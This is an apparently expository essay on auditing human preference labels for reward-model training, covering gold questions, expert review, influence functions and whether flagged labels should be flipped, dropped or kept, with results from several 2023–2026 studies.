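Writing gold questions by hand is slow, so Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) select them with a reward model in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They argue that a gold question should have an answer that is certain and look like an ordinary pair, and that a developer needs a few tens to a hundred of them. If there are only a few, labelers can work together to recognize them.

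Their method measures how far the reward model's predicted preference is from 50% and keeps the pairs where it is farthest. They tested this on six public preference datasets. On most of them, a Skywork reward model's preference matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth farthest from 50%.

This method is better suited to finding careless labelers than shared inversions. A reward model that has learned to favor confident wrong responses may do so with high certainty. The wrong response would then be recorded as the right answer, and careful labelers would fail the check. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts check the candidates, which would help if the experts verified the facts. But the method would still miss pairs on which the reward model's certainty was low.

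They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and earned a bonus for getting both right. Half of the participants saw ordinary-looking gold questions. The others saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response, as in the attention checks common in surveys. The researchers compared accuracy on the remaining seven pairs:

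| Type of gold question | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the two groups better, by 11 points compared with 7, but with only 45 people in each half, the difference is suggestive at best. Some careful people may also have failed the attention checks. In the version the researchers reproduce, one instruction is to select a response that explains how to humiliate a former partner online, although the participants' task was to choose the safer response.

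People who failed still got more than 80% of the other pairs right, so the experiment gives no sign of inverted labelers. Two questions would be too few to identify them anyway, because someone who is right 70% of the time fails at least one 51% of the time.

### Expert review of ordinary labels

A developer can have an expert recheck a sample of each labeler's work instead of preparing gold questions, but this takes far more expert time. Testing 1,000 labelers on the same 31 gold questions requires 31 expert judgments, while reviewing 31 different pairs from each labeler requires 31,000.

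Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many reviews it takes to find careless labelers. In their model, a labeler judges a fraction $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. For three of the four datasets they examined, telling a fully careful labeler from a less careful one would take about 100 to 500 reviews per person. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the test can use the true probability that people prefer each response. If a labeler gives 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to check several hundred of them. The researchers point out that a company with the budget for this could have the experts do the labeling instead, although someone would then have to assess the experts.

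So many reviews are necessary because careful people often disagree. Let $p$ be the probability that a careful labeler prefers the first response, and $p_e$ the probability that the expert does. The labeler and the expert then agree with this probability:

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = \text{average of } 4\,(p - \tfrac12)(p_e - \tfrac12)$$

The model of Liu, Wang and colleagues includes only careful and careless labelers, but setting $\eta = -1$ extends it to someone who judges carefully and always reports the opposite. The table shows how often each kind of labeler would agree with an expert who has the same preferences as the careful labelers:

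| How people split on each pair | Always careful | Careful on 80% of pairs | Always inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 30% | 58.0% | 56.4% | 42.0% |
| 95% to 5% | 90.5% | 82.4% | 9.5% |

At a 5% error rate, an expert who records only agreement would need about 10,000 reviews to separate the two kinds of careful labeler on the closer pairs, and about 190 on the clearer pairs. Separating an inverted labeler from a careful one takes about 100 reviews on the closer pairs and only three on the clearer ones. Expert review is therefore a practical way to find people who reverse their answers, especially on pairs with a clear winner, but finding people who sometimes guess takes far more work.

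An expert can find a shared inversion by checking a random sample of pairs, without reviewing every labeler. In a sample of 50 pairs from any of the three datasets above, an expert who is always right would contradict about 10 labels. Because the flip rate is the same in all three, a developer would have to look for what the errors have in common to tell which kind of inversion caused them. In the shared-inversion dataset, the worse response would sound more confident in every error. In the inverted-labeler dataset, the errors would all come from people whose other labels are also wrong, which the developer could confirm by reviewing more of their work.

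The expert must also check the facts, or they may share the labelers' bias.

### Why repeating a question passes inverted labelers

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a cheaper test, which shows some pairs to the same labeler twice and checks whether the two answers match. It needs no expert, and honest differences in taste don't count against anyone. In their model, the answers match with this probability:

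$$P(\text{same answer}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ allows for careful people who sometimes change their minds. With $\delta = 0.1$, a labeler who is always careful gives the same answer to a repeated pair 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time. About 110 repeated pairs would be enough to tell the two apart at a 5% error rate, however closely people split on the pairs.

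Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. If errors are independent, a person's two answers to the same question match 82% of the time whether that person is right 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Someone who always reads the scale backwards can get a perfect consistency score.

In the three datasets, the checks would give these rates of agreement:

| Who is compared | Random flips | Inverted labelers | Shared inversion |
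|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, asked twice | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Two different people | 68% | 68% | 100% |
| A labeler and an expert who is always right | 80% | 100% or 0%, depending on the labeler | 80% |

Repeating questions detects a problem only in the random-flip dataset, where the model would learn the right order even without a correction. Comparing labels from different people detects both the random flips and the inverted labelers. Only the expert can reveal the shared inversion, because its labels look perfect in the other two checks.

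### Paying for quality

Both 2025 papers also study how a company should pay people when it can check only a sample of their labels. They compare paying a fixed bonus for passing a test with paying an amount that rises steadily with the score. In theory, a bonus encourages labelers to do just enough to pass, and a more precise test lets them aim closer to the pass mark.

Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how far each scheme falls short of an ideal in which the company can observe quality perfectly. With $n$ checked labels, the shortfall is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for a bonus and $1/n$ for steadily rising pay. Checking 400 labels instead of 100 therefore reduces the shortfall to about 44% of its earlier size with a bonus and to 25% with rising pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues still see an advantage in the bonus, because a pass mark gives the company clearer control over the minimum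 quality.

These results assume that a labeler only chooses how much effort to put in. Real labelers can also take shortcuts, and the check determines which shortcuts earn money. If pay depends on giving the same answer twice, a labeler can earn it quickly by always choosing the more confident response, and the company would then be rewarding the rule that produces the shared-inversion dataset. Gold questions on which that rule gives the wrong answer would remove the incentive.

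### Tracing harm back to single labels

Once a developer has a trusted set, meaning pairs whose labels are known to be right, influence functions can use it to search a much larger dataset. They estimate how the model's loss on the trusted set would change if training gave one label slightly more weight. For label $i$, the influence is:

$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell_i$$

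The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the whole dataset.
2. For each training label, calculate the gradient $\nabla \ell_i$, which describes how the loss on that label changes with the model's parameters.
3. Calculate the same gradient for the trusted set, $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$.
4. Combine the two using $H^{-1}$, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This accounts for how strongly the rest of the data holds each parameter in place.

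A positive influence means that giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set. The exact calculation is impossible for a large model because $H$ is too big. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, approximate it and compress each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 labels took about 11 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. A developer could therefore test for several suspected biases, each with its own trusted set, in little extra computing time.

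Min and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They flipped 6.6% of the labels to favor longer responses in one experiment and 4.2% to favor sycophantic responses in another. The trusted sets contained pairs in which the better response was short or didn't flatter the user. A randomly chosen flipped label had higher influence than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Methods based on the model's uncertainty or on the distance to trusted examples scored the flipped label higher about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Trusted sets of only 50 pairs also worked.

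The method also found wrong labels in the original data. Using the trusted set of short responses, Min and colleagues selected the 100 labels with the most harmful influence and asked people to judge them alongside 100 random ones:

| Labels | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The search more than tripled the share of wrong labels, but 38 of the flagged labels were correct. The method itself can cause such errors. Suppose every pair in the trusted set has a hesitant right answer and a confident wrong one. Any label that favors a confident response then trains the model to favor confidence, which raises the loss on the trusted set. The label can therefore have a harmful influence even when the confident response is better. Adding pairs with confident right answers to the trusted set should reduce this problem.

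Another experiment by Min and colleagues is closer to a shared inversion, because its simulated labeler consistently applies the wrong standard. "Bob" labeled 8,218 HelpSteer2 pairs using a weighted sum of human ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An expert, "Alice", labeled 432 pairs using better weights, which penalized verbosity. The researchers used influence scores to identify which of Bob's labels helped or harmed predictions of Alice's choices, then adjusted his weights accordingly. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, while two distance-based methods reduced it. About 50 labels from Alice were enough. Real labelers would be harder to correct than Bob, who saw the same ratings as Alice and differed from her only in how he weighted them.

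The trusted set has to resemble the data being checked. When Min and colleagues replaced their trusted pairs from HH-RLHF with pairs from HelpSteer2, the detection rate for length fell from 80% to 62%, little better than the simpler methods.

Outside evidence also has to be more accurate than the data it is used to check. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) used 100 held-out pairs to search about 8,500 comparisons of summaries for harmful labels. Removing the 10% of labels with the most harmful influence improved a small reward model's accuracy by 1.5%, which wasn't statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. The held-out labels came from the same kind of crowd workers as the training labels. If those workers shared an inversion, the held-out labels would contain it too, and the search would flag correct labels as harmful.

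## Should flagged labels be flipped, dropped or kept?

Flipping a flagged label makes sense only with strong evidence that it is wrong, such as a check against human-verified answers. With weaker evidence, dropping the label is usually safer, and dropping mostly did better in experiments that tried both on the same labels. Some flagged labels reflect a different but defensible view rather than an error, and flipping one records the opposite of what the labeler preferred.

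### What each choice costs

Suppose each flagged label is wrong with probability $q$. Keeping these labels leaves a share $q$ wrong, flipping them leaves $1-q$ wrong, and dropping them leaves none wrong but loses the data. If a correct label is worth 1 unit to training and a wrong one costs $c$ units, the average value of a flagged label is:

$$\text{keep: } (1-q) - cq, \qquad \text{flip: } q - c(1-q), \qquad \text{drop: } 0$$

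| Cost of a wrong label | Keep if $q$ is | Drop if $q$ is | Flip if $q$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 50% | – | Above 50% |
| 2 | Below 33% | 33% to 67% | Above 67% |
| 4 | Below 20% | 20% to 80% | Above 80% |

It is reasonable to assume that a wrong label does as much harm as a correct one does good if it just cancels a correct label on a similar pair. The harm is greater if a mistake would be dangerous, or if the model already ranks the responses correctly. In the earlier example of a two-point lead, a wrong label has about seven times the effect of a correct one, so dropping the label is best when $q$ is between about 12% and 88%.

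Real flags often fall in the range where dropping is best. Of the 100 HH-RLHF labels that Min and colleagues rated most harmful, people judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. If ties have no effect and $c$ is 1, flipping all 100 gains 9 units. If $c$ is 2, flipping loses 29 units and keeping loses 56, so dropping is best because it loses nothing.

A developer can also pay an expert to relabel a flagged example. This adds the most value where dropping it would otherwise be best, because keeping, flipping or dropping the example would add no value.

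### Evidence for flipping

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on the original human labels and flipped every label it contradicted. These were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. They then trained a small Qwen model with DPO on each version of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its responses with those of the same model before DPO, and gave these win rates:

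| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped where the reward model disagreed | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o's own labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |

With about 4,000 test prompts, the 4.7-point gain on HH-RLHF is probably real, but the 0.8-point gain on TL;DR could be due to chance.

The win rates don't establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. If 11% of HH-RLHF's labels are inverted, as roughly estimated earlier from the audit by Song and colleagues, then at most 44% of the flipped labels were wrong beforehand, and flipping raised the share of wrong labels from 11% to at least 14%. The trained model could still have improved because the new labels follow a more uniform rule, which is easier to learn. Wang and colleagues also saw gains from flipping, but they flipped only the 10% of labels with the lowest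 margins.

The judge, Claude, may also have shared some of the reward model's biases. Anthropic makes Claude and also collected HH-RLHF, the reward model's training data, so both models may favor similar responses. But a shared bias toward long answers is an unlikely explanation, because the judge was instructed to favor concise ones. The judge also didn't simply reward whatever an AI system prefers, since training on GPT-4o's labels gave the worst results. Xu and colleagues report no comparison by human judges, so a subtler shared bias remains possible.

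Their main goal was to save human labor. In the RLTHF method:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model learns from these labels.
2. The reward model ranks the pairs by margin. The method flips the labels it contradicts most strongly, and people relabel some of the next most doubtful pairs.
3. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated several times, and from the labels with high margins. The cycle then starts again.

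With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. But the "human" answers in this test were the flipped labels, so they came partly from a reward model and would be easier for another reward model to predict.

Flipping labels based only on a model's own predictions gained almost nothing in a test on HH-RLHF. The test started from the labels of the weaker GPT-4o mini. Five rounds without human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while the version with human labels reached 87.7%.

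*Skywork-Reward-V2* flipped labels after checking them against human judgments. It first discarded 14 million of 40 million pairs, using a reward model trained on human-verified labels and other AI checks. Its best model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6 when discarded labels were flipped and those pairs added back, though some of the gain may come from having more data. The human judgments were probably important, because in a separate test, filtering by people raised a reward model's average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by AI judges alone raised it by only 0.1.

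### Dropping and flipping the same labels

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared dropping flagged labels with flipping them. They flagged labels with five methods on four datasets, trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each version of the data, and scored the results with a separate reward model. Dropping scored higher than flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. It also beat training on the untouched data in 13 cases, while flipping did so in three.

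Two of the five ways used votes by six public reward models. These are the average scores:

| Dataset | Untouched | Most models opposed the label: dropped | Most opposed: flipped | All six opposed: dropped | All six opposed: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.28 | 6.84 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.20 |
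| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.21 | 5.37 |

When all six models opposed a label, flipping did about as well as dropping. The calculation above predicts this if unanimously opposed labels are more likely to be wrong. However, some of the scores are erratic, so small differences in the table mean little. On PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, dropping the unanimously opposed labels halved the score, but dropping a larger set that included them raised it.

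These results also make the RLTHF finding less certain. On HH-RLHF, flipping labels that conflicted with outside models helped. But when Yeh and Li flipped labels that conflicted with models trained on HH-RLHF itself, which is closer to what Xu and colleagues did, the score fell from 6.00 to 5.25.

Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 to look for an explanation. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses were generic or made up, so neither order of the labels was useful. Flipping may have done extra harm because the model first learned to imitate the chosen responses, which after a flip were the ones labelers had rejected.

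### Labels that express a different view

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied pairs on which several people had given conflicting labels. Leaving out cases where every preference was slight, annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have more than one, and these were among the most common:

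| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Being outvoted is therefore weak evidence that a label is inverted. If labels are wrong only on pairs where a response contains an error, at most 24% of the outvoted labels in these samples are wrong. Keeping them would then be best unless a wrong label does more than three times as much harm as a correct one does good.

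Apparent dissent can also depend on how the developer asks the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge pairs of HH-RLHF responses twice, once by rating each response alone and once by comparing the two. For about 12% of pairs, a student's ratings favored one response but their direct comparison favored the other. Most pairs that provoked strong disagreement in one format did not do so in the other. A single opposing label therefore doesn't establish that someone holds a minority view.

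An audit can also flag labels that reflect different values rather than errors. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general reward models agreed with the recorded labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a scorer trained on safety data agreed only 45.2% of the time. An audit based on the safety scorer would flag more than half of the dataset. Flipping those labels would replace one set of priorities with another, since GPT-4's ratings didn't cover safety. The low agreement doesn't show that most of the labels favor unsafe responses, because many of the pairs probably raise no safety issue, and the scorer's preferences on those may mean little.

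### Dropping people can change the verdict

Dropping labels can also change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators changes 18.6% of majority verdicts in PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers simulated majority votes by five people at a time. Compared with votes by the whole group, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. They don't explain how these counts produce the 18.6%.

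The more consistent half also rated harm about 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half removes mostly lenient votes. Whether this makes the verdicts more accurate depends partly on how the researchers measured inconsistency. They compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Someone who carefully separates mild from serious privacy risks can look less consistent than someone who condemns them all equally. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

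PRISM offers clearer cases, because some people rated exactly the same response more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and sorted them by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Share of the 44 cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 57% | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 32% | Ask the question more carefully |
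| Confusion about the task | 9% | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| A real but unsettled view | 2% | Keep the label |

For example, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. None of the four causes justifies flipping labels. Dropping the first person's labels loses almost no information, but the second person's may still contain some.

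### How to tell an error from a dissenting view

Someone who keeps giving the same answer against the majority may have the scale backwards or may sincerely disagree. Repeating the question doesn't separate these cases, but four other kinds of evidence can help:

| Evidence | Points to an error | Points to a different view |
|---|---|---|
| Type of question | The answer can be checked | The answer depends on values or taste |
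| Stated reason | It contradicts the label, or the labeler later rejects it | It supports the label, and the labeler stands by it |
| Gold questions on facts | The labeler fails them | The labeler passes them |
| Range of topics | Opposition appears on every topic | Opposition is confined to a contested topic |

Suppose someone labels 200 pairs, 40 of them about politics, and agrees with the majority on 90% of the nonpolitical pairs but only 20% of the political ones. Their overall agreement is 76%, which looks like slightly careless work. A method that estimated trust separately for each topic would give this person a negative value on politics and reverse those labels. Reversal worked for the inverted labelers that Hosseini and colleagues simulated, but here it would turn a dissenter's labels into extra votes for the majority. The same pattern on medical questions could be a misunderstanding,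 and gold questions could show whether it is.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested whether annotators' stated reasons can separate errors from valid disagreement. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and marked which made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

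By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per item, so a lot of the disagreement was valid. A similar second round could work for preference pairs, but it would miss sincere mistakes because someone with a false belief will probably defend the same explanation again.

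Asking annotators for reasons is also expensive, and people can be wrong about why they chose a response. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* proposes models that infer each annotator's rules from their labels alone. It recommends quality control for labeling mistakes, clearer instructions for ambiguous policies, and deliberation where annotators hold different values. All three problems can produce the same flagged label, so a developer who flips flagged labels automatically may never fix the unclear instructions that caused some of them.

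### One shared standard or several groups?

A single standard is easiest to defend for facts and safety, where a developer can reasonably count even a sincere label as wrong. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta left out every pair in which the chosen response was unsafe and the other was safe, arguing that people would also prefer the safer response.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that users of LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena) tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. Some of the original votes were probably sincere, so the result shows that flipping labels can enforce a chosen rule, whether or not the voters made mistakes.

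A shared standard is harder to justify when labels reflect taste. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested candidate annotators on 25 questions and hired the 16 who agreed most with the paper's student authors. This screens out careless workers but can also exclude people whose tastes differ from the authors'. The project later removed one annotator who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That rate is typical of guessing, so dropping those labels made more sense than reversing them, although unusual taste could produce the same rate.

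The reason to model several groups is that a single reward model hides the minority's preference. Suppose 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one. A program that picks the response with the higher reward score will choose the short answer every time. If the developer drops the 40%'s labels as errors, they also lose the evidence that anyone wanted more detail.

One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues built such models and trained them on every annotator's label. These models told disputed pairs from agreed ones better than standard reward models did, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A developer could use the range to have a chatbot ask what the user wants. Another remedy is to learn separate preferences for different people. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite work by Poddar and colleagues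 in which reward models that distinguished between users did 10% to 25% better than existing approaches.

Modeling groups also has drawbacks. Each group has fewer labels than the full dataset, and the chatbot needs a way to identify each user's group. Ghafouri and colleagues add that these methods make sense only for real preferences, since a model of someone's random answers doesn't represent anyone's values.

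Fitting a separate model to each group can also preserve mistakes. A model fitted to people who like being agreed with would learn to endorse their false beliefs. A developer can avoid this by letting the models differ on length, tone and contested values while holding them all to the same facts.
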